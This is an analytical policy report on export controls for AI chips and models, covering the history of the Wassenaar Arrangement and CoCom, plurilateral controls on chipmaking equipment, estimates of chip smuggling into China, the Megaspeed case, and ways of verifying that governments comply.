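The regimes answer that their controls make trade possible. A government will allow the sale of a sensitive chemical or machine only if it trusts the buyer's country to keep the product out of weapons programmes, and the Australia Group argues that export controls provide that trust. Wassenaar's members also promise in their founding text not to impede genuine civilian transactions, and any country that meets the criteria can apply to join.

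India's history partly supports this reply. India was once sceptical of the regimes, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to its first nuclear test. But it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, and it chaired Wassenaar's plenary in 2023.

India could join export control regimes partly because it makes the kinds of goods they control. Wassenaar's criteria include whether a country produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, so a country that only buys advanced technology has little chance of gaining a vote on the rules. Outsiders also cannot check whether members honour their promise not to impede civilian trade, because members keep their reports of refused exports confidential.

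China is a less convincing critic than a poor importing country would be. According to SIPRI, China's own export controls now go far beyond the regimes' lists, and it has used them against Japan as well as the United States. Yet at the end of 2025 it published a white paper stressing its part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its contacts with the other regimes.

### What Wassenaar controls on AI

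The Wassenaar Arrangement does not control AI models or their weights. The Arrangement's *About Us* lists nine categories of dual-use goods, including electronics, computers and information security, and none is specific to AI. The intrusion-software controls cover specially designed tools, which general-purpose models are not. Open-weight models would probably escape control anyway, because the list exempts software in the public domain.

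The Wassenaar list covers some semiconductors and advanced computers. But the EU's recent additions on advanced computing chips include items that Russia had kept off that list. The US Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights also had no counterpart there. At their June 2026 plenary, Australia Group members noted AI's benefits and risks but announced no control on it.

If a government proposed a control on model weights, it would need Russia's consent. Wassenaar's own test of foreign availability would also count against the proposal, because Chinese companies outside the Arrangement already publish strong models. Even if the plenary agreed at the first attempt, the EU would probably need almost another year to make the control law, while most estimates put developers outside the Arrangement four to eight months behind. Those developers would therefore probably have matched the models that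 prompted the control before it took effect in Europe.

Later models would be easier to cover, since a control already in force would apply to them from release. But the members would have to keep raising the threshold as capabilities spread, or exporters would need licences for models that foreigners could download elsewhere. Raising it would also require consensus, so a single member could keep an outdated control in place.

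## Plurilateral controls among like-minded suppliers

Governments that cannot get a control past Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on it among themselves. Each member of such a plurilateral group writes much the same restriction into its own law. The group can refuse to admit a rival supplier that would block its decisions. It can also target a particular country, which Wassenaar's founding text rules out.

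A plurilateral control also differs from a unilateral one that foreign companies obey under pressure. Under a plurilateral control, a Dutch company needs a Dutch licence because Dutch ministers chose to require one. Under a unilateral American control, the company needs an American licence even for a machine built in the Netherlands, because the foreign direct product rule puts the machine under American jurisdiction. The AI Diffusion Rule favoured 18 allies, but it was unilateral because Washington chose them and wrote the terms.

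| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who can block a control | Whom it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, with allies under pressure | One state, whose rules reach foreign companies | No foreign government | Any country that state chooses |
| Plurilateral | Suppliers that choose one another | Usually each member, for its own exports only | Often one or two countries, named or not |
| Multilateral | Suppliers that every existing member accepts | Any member, for the whole group | Officially, no particular state |

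In practice the first two often overlap, because an ally may adopt its own control mainly to avoid an American one.

### CoCom, 1949 to 1994

In November 1949 the United States and six West European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. They soon extended the embargo to China. CoCom grew to 17 members, consisting of Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty, and members applied common lists of arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods through their own laws.

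CoCom had a closed membership and a stricter consensus rule than Wassenaar's. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item to the Soviet Union had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could veto it. Under Wassenaar, Italy may approve a sale that Germany has refused.

The embargo kept advanced computers, precision machine tools and modern telecommunications equipment from the Soviet bloc for decades. As late as 1990, the American government stopped a group of Western and Japanese companies from laying a fibre-optic cable across the Soviet Union. Soviet computer makers copied older IBM machines, and Soviet agents bought newer equipment through front companies. Nobody can say exactly how much of the Soviet technological lag the embargo caused, because central planning also gave factories little reason to innovate. But Moscow probably would not have run expensive smuggling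 networks for goods it could easily make or buy.

Some of that smuggling went through neutral countries, so in the 1980s the United States offered countries outside CoCom the same easier licensing as members if they adopted comparable controls. Austria and Switzerland were among those that qualified. BIS made much the same offer again in 2024.

Members disagreed throughout about how strict the controls should be. From 1952 they controlled exports to China more strictly than exports to the Soviet Union, until Britain abandoned the difference in 1957 and others followed. In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, members asked for many more exceptions. The United States asked for the most, although it usually wanted the strictest lists. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington stopped seeking exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union and opposed those that others wanted.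 Exporters in Europe and Japan could reasonably conclude that the rules followed American foreign policy.

The worst breach of CoCom's controls came from companies in member countries. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The export papers described a simpler machine that needed no CoCom approval. In December 1985 Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for the trading company involved, reported the sale to CoCom. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial.

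The case became a public scandal in 1987. American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter and so harder to track, although some analysts pointed out that the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, Japan raised its penalties, and Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from the American market for three years. CoCom had no power to punish violators, so it depended on national governments for enforcement. Japanese officials had been responsible for checking the Japanese company's paperwork, and the strongest penalty came from the US Congress.

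CoCom ended because its members no longer agreed that they faced a common enemy. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, they wanted to trade with Russia and support its reforms, and they dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994. Russia was a founding member of CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States wanted Wassenaar members to notify one another before sensitive sales, but several allies did not want other countries to have a say over their exports again.

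### Chipmaking equipment

The clearest modern case is the equipment used to make advanced chips. The American controls of October 2022 left a gap because Japanese and Dutch companies make some of the most important machines. Washington cannot do much to slow China's progress without the allies that supply memory chips and chipmaking equipment, according to an article from the MIT Center for International Studies. The article adds that Japan cooperated in 2023 after a surge in exports of this equipment to China.

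The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. In July, Japan began to require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. In September, the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. These are a generation older than its extreme ultraviolet machines, but chipmakers can still use them to produce fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its rules, which control the equipment itself and leave licensing officials to decide which buyers to refuse.

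The lists did not match exactly. In late 2023 the United States began requiring American licences for two slightly older ASML models, the 1970i and the 1980i, when they were going to certain Chinese factories. The Dutch extended their own list in September 2024. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, reports that ASML then told shareholders that licensing for both models would move from Washington to The Hague. The article presents this as a success for flexible diplomacy, which it was, but the Dutch acted after Washington had already claimed the power to license their machines.

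### How one item becomes a matched control

The September 2024 BIS framework extends the three governments' approach to chipmaking equipment to a range of other technologies. These include quantum computers, which Russia had reportedly kept off the Wassenaar list.

Governments first have to agree on what to control. Their experts had discussed quantum computers at Wassenaar before several governments published the same technical limits. These limits cover machines with as few as 34 connected, working qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) if their error rate is low enough.

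Each government then writes those limits into its own law. France did so in February 2024, using a power in EU law that lets a member state control unlisted items on public security grounds. Britain followed in March, Canada in June and Italy in July, according to a CSIS timeline. BIS published its version, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), on 6 September, and Japan expanded its controls two days later. British officials said they wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system", while Japan spoke of supplementing Wassenaar.

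The American rule requires a licence to export quantum computers almost anywhere, including to allies, but BIS created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). If BIS finds that another country has an equivalent control on an item, it lists the country beside that item in a public table, and exporters no longer need a licence to ship the item there. Within two weeks, BIS had added Denmark, Finland and Japan to parts of the table (*Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations*, 2024). By CSIS's count, eleven countries had adopted or announced similar controls, and the exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for each.

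An American company selling such a computer to a laboratory in Japan would check that the table lists Japan beside the item, then enter the code C70 in its electronic export filing, as *New BIS License Type C70* (2024) instructs, before shipping. If the laboratory later passed the machine to a British university, the exception could cover that too, since it extends to re-exports among eligible countries and transfers within them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A sale to a Chinese company would need a Japanese licence and, because the machine came from the United States, an American one.

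The rule also allowed companies in certain partner countries to keep receiving American technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the most advanced chips, if their project had begun by 6 September 2024 and the exporter filed annual reports.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) calls this "a new plurilateral control regime". However, it has very little of a regime's formal structure. It has no charter or vote, and BIS alone decides which countries' controls are equivalent. Even with matching control lists, Japan could license a sale to a buyer that the United States would refuse.

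Separate national lists also left a gap in controls inside the European Union. Goods move freely between member states, so a company could send an item from a country that controlled it to one that did not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the European Commission, cited this gap in 2024 when arguing for uniform EU controls. The Commission narrowed it in September 2025 by adding items to the EU list.

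### Wassenaar minus one

American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" at their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. The phrase covers three plans. The other members could expel Russia, though Russia can block this. They could found a new regime, or they could keep Wassenaar for the controls all members still agree on and coordinate their own controls on everything else.

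Governments have in effect chosen the last of these options. It takes little effort, but each country decides alone what to copy and when. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained in 2024 that the blockage in Wassenaar was producing more inconsistent unilateral decisions, even within the EU. VDMA, which represents German and other European engineering companies, wanted Wassenaar's members to adopt the proposals they had discussed, whatever Russia did. Two Swedish industry groups preferred a separate EU regime.

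In April 2024, Japan's trade ministry described the export control system as "at a turning point" and suggested working with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Cooperation with these countries could help limit diversion.

### The argument for a new regime

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein had already argued in May 2022 for a new regime in which a core group of "techno-democracies" would control what the four existing regimes could not. Wolf ran export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, and Weinstein was then a researcher at Georgetown University.

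Russia's veto was one of their reasons. The other, which would remain even if Russia left, was that the older regimes exist to prevent the spread of weapons, and most allies had built their laws around the regimes' lists. Those governments therefore had little power to control an ordinary commercial product on the grounds that it would help China dominate a technology or that a police force would use it to censor and track people. For widely sold products, Wolf and Weinstein thought governments also need to restrict particular users and uses, since controlling every sale would do more harm than good.

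Wolf and Weinstein believed the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown that plurilateral controls were possible. Within weeks, allies changed their laws to stop exports of unlisted goods to Russia, and officials who had rarely spoken began coordinating daily. Wolf and Weinstein feared that this coordination would fade unless governments created an institution to maintain it.

Their plan began with a joint statement of what the allies had already done about Russia, followed by a charter. The first new control would align members' restrictions on military users in countries under arms embargoes. Each member would need a law allowing controls on named countries, users and uses, and enough technical staff to apply it. In return, members would face fewer restrictions on trade with one another and be exempt from most of the American rules that apply to foreign-made goods.

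More than four years later, no such regime exists, though the United States has adopted parts of the bargain. The IEC exception rewards countries that match American controls. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it expected to impose adequate controls of their own.

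### Law, interests and pressure

Critics doubt that allies have the legal power to join plurilateral controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 analysis by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, states that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot control items that Wassenaar does not. This is overstated, since both did so in 2023 and again in 2024. But those controls covered types of equipment and named no country. A rule aimed openly at China would be harder to fit into laws written around the old multilateral regimes. Changing those laws takes time, as the critics say, and Wolf and Weinstein gave this as a reason to start early.

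Members' differing interests are a harder problem. ASML earned between 27 and 33 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China, depending on the account, so the Netherlands would lose far more from a complete ban than a country with no such company. China can also retaliate against one member at a time. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company, partly under American pressure. China retaliated against the company, causing shortages that shut down Honda plants in Mexico. An EU country is especially exposed because it issues its own licences and the EU has no equivalent of BIS.

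Wolf and Weinstein proposed beginning with a few controls, because different countries would agree about different technologies. CoCom's history offers some support for this approach, since its members disagreed over China in the 1950s but still maintained the embargo on the Soviet Union for decades. However, they faced a Soviet military threat in central Europe. Fewer governments see China as that kind of threat, and CSIS reports that European allies worry about controls that would openly target it.

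American pressure can make agreement harder still. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American controls to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to companies using American technology under licence, to try to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls in November.

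Congress may now repeat this approach with chipmaking equipment. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, gave allied suppliers 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to adopt controls with the same practical effect as American ones. After that, the United States would claim jurisdiction over their exports, and could lift the restrictions once an ally complied. The later House version allowed 240 days. Despite its name, the bill would create a unilateral control and put pressure on allies to match it.

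The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November and called its extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It prefers to decide case by case and fears that a ban would speed up China's efforts to build its own chipmaking machines.

Congressional leaders nevertheless agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation. They softened a ban on repairing restricted machines already in China so that companies can repair them with American permission, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has not yet passed the bill.

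Supporters of such threats can point to the 1970i and 1980i machines, which an American rule covered before a Dutch one replaced it. They can also argue that slow diplomacy gives Chinese companies time to stockpile. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory chip companies have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But threats work only where the product depends on American parts or technology, and they work best on a government that already partly agrees. They also use up goodwill that Washington needs for the next control.

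The negotiations also need skilled people. Benson and Linafelter report that BIS has lost many staff, including experts who negotiated earlier agreements on chipmaking equipment. A plurilateral group depends more on such people than Wassenaar does, because it has no secretariat to keep the work going.

A group of the willing may shrink until it contains only governments that would have acted anyway. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are prepared to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. Size matters less if the group includes the suppliers that the target needs. Three governments could restrict lithography exports effectively because ASML and its Japanese competitors dominate the market, but they could do little about a product that dozens of countries make. The IEC table also lets governments avoid choosing between a small group and a weak rule for all,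 since a country can join for one item and stay out for another.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 ten governments signed an accord on AI technologies and their supply chains. It built on Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 with six partners, who promised to build secure technology supply chains together (Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). By June 2026 its participants also included India, the UAE, the Netherlands and the EU (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026).

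Of these countries, only the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the new declaration on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints it in full. The signatories state a "common understanding" that sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure need protection. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, if their theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage.

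The declaration does not require any signatory to refuse an export. It has no control list, licensing rule, deadline or penalty, and signatories need not respect each other's refusals. They reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each government's policy as it was. They also resolve to set up working groups, including one on security and resilience. Three days later, the UAE's news agency described the five groups as "proposed" and said that participants had discussed what they could deliver over the next six months (WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026)).

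The declaration also does not mention AI models, their weights or hosted access. Stolen weights would fit the words "software" and "knowledge" well enough, so a working group could take them up. The declaration is much harder to interpret as covering a foreigner querying a model on an American server, unless members later agree that such use is an unauthorised transfer or misuse.

The list of signatories matters as much as the wording. It includes Gulf states that buy many AI chips, as well as Israel and Singapore, which are outside Wassenaar. The Netherlands, the only country that makes the most advanced lithography machines, did not sign that day. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

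China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to the paraphrase in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), although the accord's signatories have not yet agreed to withhold anything from China. For a control to work, they will have to choose an item to restrict, such as the weights of models above some level of hacking ability, and each write the restriction into law. India and the Gulf states would then have to decide whether to turn away Chinese customers.

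## Enforcement: catching those who break the rules

A state enforces export controls on people and companies under its own jurisdiction by inspecting their shipments, fining or prosecuting them, and cutting them off from its suppliers. It does little of the everyday checking itself and relies on whoever can see the transaction. Verification, by contrast, means finding out whether other governments apply the controls they have promised.

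| Object of control | Who has to check | Remedy after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The exporter, then customs and BIS agents | Seize goods still in reach, prosecute the seller, blacklist the buyer |
| Rented computing power | The data centre operator and whoever supplies its chips | End the contract, refuse further chips |
| Hosted access | The model's developer | Close the account |
| Published weights | Nobody | None that works |

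### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips, so researchers infer the total from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents (computing power measured in units of one Nvidia H100) into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. By comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's lawful purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000.

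Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. The second method used the resale market in China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors openly seek customers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors by the likely sales of each and allowed for buyers who bypass them, giving about 700,000.

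The weakest step in Epoch AI's estimate is scaling up from known cases to total smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 per cent of diversion becomes known, partly because that is the rate for tax evasion, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. For the same known cases, a 10 per cent rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent rate. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips in its list of diversions, and no court has ruled on the full quantity in either.

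Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. The overlap is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from the CNAS paper.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' figures for the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six.

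Public documents that name particular chips show far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and at least 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes in about six months. C4ADS considers these totals almost certainly too low.

### Prosecutions

By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). In the largest case, they accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that passed many of them to China. The indictment traces $510 million of servers to China over about two months in 2025.

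The Operation Gatekeeper investigation shows how an exporter's checks can fail. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, admitted using his company to smuggle Nvidia chips, in a scheme involving at least $160 million of them. He had told Lenovo, which was selling him $55.6 million of hardware, that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, but The Wire China reports that Hsu then changed his methods and kept smuggling. The Justice Department has also charged two other men, one of whom faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

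The Atlanta seizure was unusual because it happened before the chips left the country. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested the owner of a Californian server business accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Southeast Asia. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that would need authorisation over a mobile network, notes that investigators reconstructed these diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later, by which time the chips were out of reach.

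### Penalties and inspectors

BIS has collected its largest recent penalties from established companies. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, about $252 million for shipments to a listed Chinese company in 2021 and 2022. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million in July 2025. Bosch paid about half the value of its shipments to Huawei after reporting its own violation. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the twelve months to May, most of it from Applied Materials and Cadence.

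Such fines give a large company good reason to improve its checks, but they may not deter a smuggler. Epoch AI suggests that chips can resell in China for 50 to 100 per cent more than the manufacturer's price. If the authorities detected a quarter of shipments and always collected the maximum fine, fines would average half the value of the goods shipped, which even the smallest mark-up would cover. Most smugglers also work through shell companies with little to seize. The threat of prison probably deters smugglers more than fines do, but only those whom American police can arrest.

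BIS has few people to detect violations. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff for all its work and roughly a dozen officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. Officers abroad and visiting agents completed about 1,500 checks on foreign buyers in 2023, across all types of controlled items. BIS has since lost experienced staff, and it estimates that the November 2026 rule on remote access will bring about a hundred more licence applications a year.

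### Megaspeed

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that it also sent chips into China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors but that Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not announced charges against it.

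The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia replied that it had Commerce's permission.

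Officials also argued over whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods and usually cannot get one. Listing requires no criminal conviction. An interagency committee chaired by Commerce considers new names. State, Defense and Energy also have seats, but Treasury and the US Trade Representative do not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

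People familiar with the discussions said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted a listing because it could worsen trade tensions with China, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. The Commerce Department denied that a reported confrontation between Lutnick and Bessent took place. The Justice Department reportedly asked Commerce to pause its own work on the case, which may explain part of the delay more innocently. But Reuters reported in June that the administration was holding back more than 100 other listings to avoid provoking Beijing, and a criminal investigation of one company cannot explain those.

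The dispute became public in November 2026, after reports of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive whom some American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the suspicion groundless, and the US attorney general said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

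On 23 November, Commerce listed Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. These were its first listings since October 2025. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in smuggling, but according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, the evidence for this was unclear. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

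Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's supply of Nvidia chips, because most of them come from Taiwan and Commerce had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under American jurisdiction wherever they are made. The listing moves applications from case-by-case review by BIS to a presumption of denial.

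The case also shows how much American enforcement depends on other governments. Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed, but they say the country does not enforce other states' unilateral controls. Singapore can act when someone breaks its own laws, and in February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about the end user. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that he had received no evidence that Megaspeed's subsidiary had broken Malaysian law. Singapore says it has received only "limited" help from the United States despite repeated requests, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

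### Customer checks at data centres

For years the US government generally allowed the renting that made up Megaspeed's business with Alibaba. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre operator in Megaspeed's position has had to identify its customers and their owners. Apex is based in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so the November rule's limit on computing power applies to it.

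The supplier must warn the operator that a later change of use may need BIS's authorisation. If the operator withholds information and the supplier ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). BIS already treated "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding such knowledge, as an aggravating factor, as senators noted in a letter to Commerce about Supermicro that the Senate Banking Committee published.

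BIS will also receive new monthly reports, which American companies must file if they use the exemption for Malaysia and the four other countries. According to National Law Review (2026), each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the product, quantity and destination.

One objection is cost. Dechert, which advises lenders, warns that a delayed licence can hold up a project, remove its main customer and reduce the value of the chips that secure its loans. BIS reviews applications case by case, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that the remote access rule does not list the factors for deciding them. A bank therefore has little basis for estimating the risk.

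Even after checking a customer's company documents, an operator may not know who the customer is working for. Control can come through debt as well as shares. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing power and took security over some of their assets, including the whole business of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Someone who checked only the subsidiary's shareholders would have missed this. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the industry, so they are weak evidence of wrongdoing.

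Enforcement may be the larger problem. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but Commerce has to apply it. Shepardson and Chiacu report in *Bessent blames Commerce Dept over lack of export controls* that Bessent, asked whether Congress needed to act on export controls, said the government already had the powers it needed and that they "just need to be implemented".

### What AI developers can check

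Since Commerce withdrew the June order, developers have mainly relied on their own terms of service to decide which foreigners may use a hosted model. OpenAI's published list of supported countries leaves out China, and in July 2024 the company began blocking API traffic from places not on the list. Anthropic also applies its rule on majority ownership.

A developer can use four kinds of evidence to catch users who break the rules. A user's network address indicates a location, though not reliably. Payment details identify the payer, who may be an intermediary. Ownership records help with companies but not individuals. A user's behavior, such as the number, timing and similarity of requests, is harder to disguise, but the developer sees it only after access has begun.

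In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese laboratory, MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so most of the accounts may have looked ordinary individually. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges of suspected distillation. The increase may reflect more evasion or better detection.

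*China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that a House committee repeated the accusation in April, describing "industrial-scale fraud" against American developers. No outside body audits the developers' checks or their counts. Developers have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their models, but less reason to turn away a paying customer who copies nothing.

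### Do leaks show that controls fail?

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. Critics can argue that the controls therefore impose costs on honest exporters while the chips still reach China. CNAS agrees that smuggling on this scale significantly undermines American policy, but concludes that the government should enforce the controls better.

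Defenders reply that even leaky controls make computing power scarcer and more expensive. A Chinese buyer who pays 1.5 to 2 times the normal price gets only half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's. If leaks account for almost half of China's computing power, closing them all would nearly double that ratio, so better enforcement could achieve a lot. But some of the gap would exist without controls, because Chinese AI companies have much less money. Six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

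Nobody systematically collects resale prices for chips in China, which would be the most useful of the missing evidence. If chips cost little more there than elsewhere, the controls add little cost. A lasting premium would show that the controls still raise costs, and a rise after a prosecution would suggest that enforcement works. Epoch AI's range comes from scattered press reports.

Random inspections would give a better estimate of how much smuggling goes undetected. BIS mostly investigates buyers it already suspects, so its cases reveal little about other buyers. If inspectors chose data centres at random and compared the chips on site with the sales records, they could estimate the share of chips that had gone missing, at least in countries that let them in.

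It also matters who gets the chips. A thousand smuggled chips scattered among small firms and universities help China's leading developers much less than the same number in one cluster. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. At least some of the leaked computing power therefore seems to be reaching China's leading developers.

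If Commerce enforces it, the February 2027 deadline for existing data centres will test whether even an imperfect control delays Chinese developers. If they lose their rented chips and then take longer to release new models, that would be evidence that it does. If releases continue at the same pace, researchers would need to find out whether the developers had replaced the rented chips with smuggled ones or could manage without them.

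## Verification: knowing whether other governments comply

The United States can jail smugglers without learning whether Japan or the Netherlands is keeping its promise to control the same exports. Finding that out requires verification, and the existing supplier regimes do little to help because they rely on notices and trust. A breach may come to light only by luck, as when a former trading company employee told CoCom about Toshiba Machine's sales.

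Members of a regime for frontier AI would have to satisfy one another on four points.

| What members must show | Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are where their owners declared | Timed signals, backed by inspections | Early versions in use | Says nothing about undeclared chips |
| Barred users do not get listed models | Audits of developers' access records | No outside audits yet | Front companies and stolen accounts |
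| Developers guard their weights | Security inspections | Designs exist | A stolen copy leaves nothing missing |
| Nobody is hiding a training run | Power data, usage logs, special hardware | Hardware probably years away | A large data centre can hide a run among ordinary work |

### Locating chips with timed signals

Advanced AI chips hold a secret key that they can use to sign a message and prove their identity. To locate a chip, a server at a known place (a "landmark") sends it a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply two milliseconds after sending the number, the chip must be within 200 kilometres and therefore outside China.

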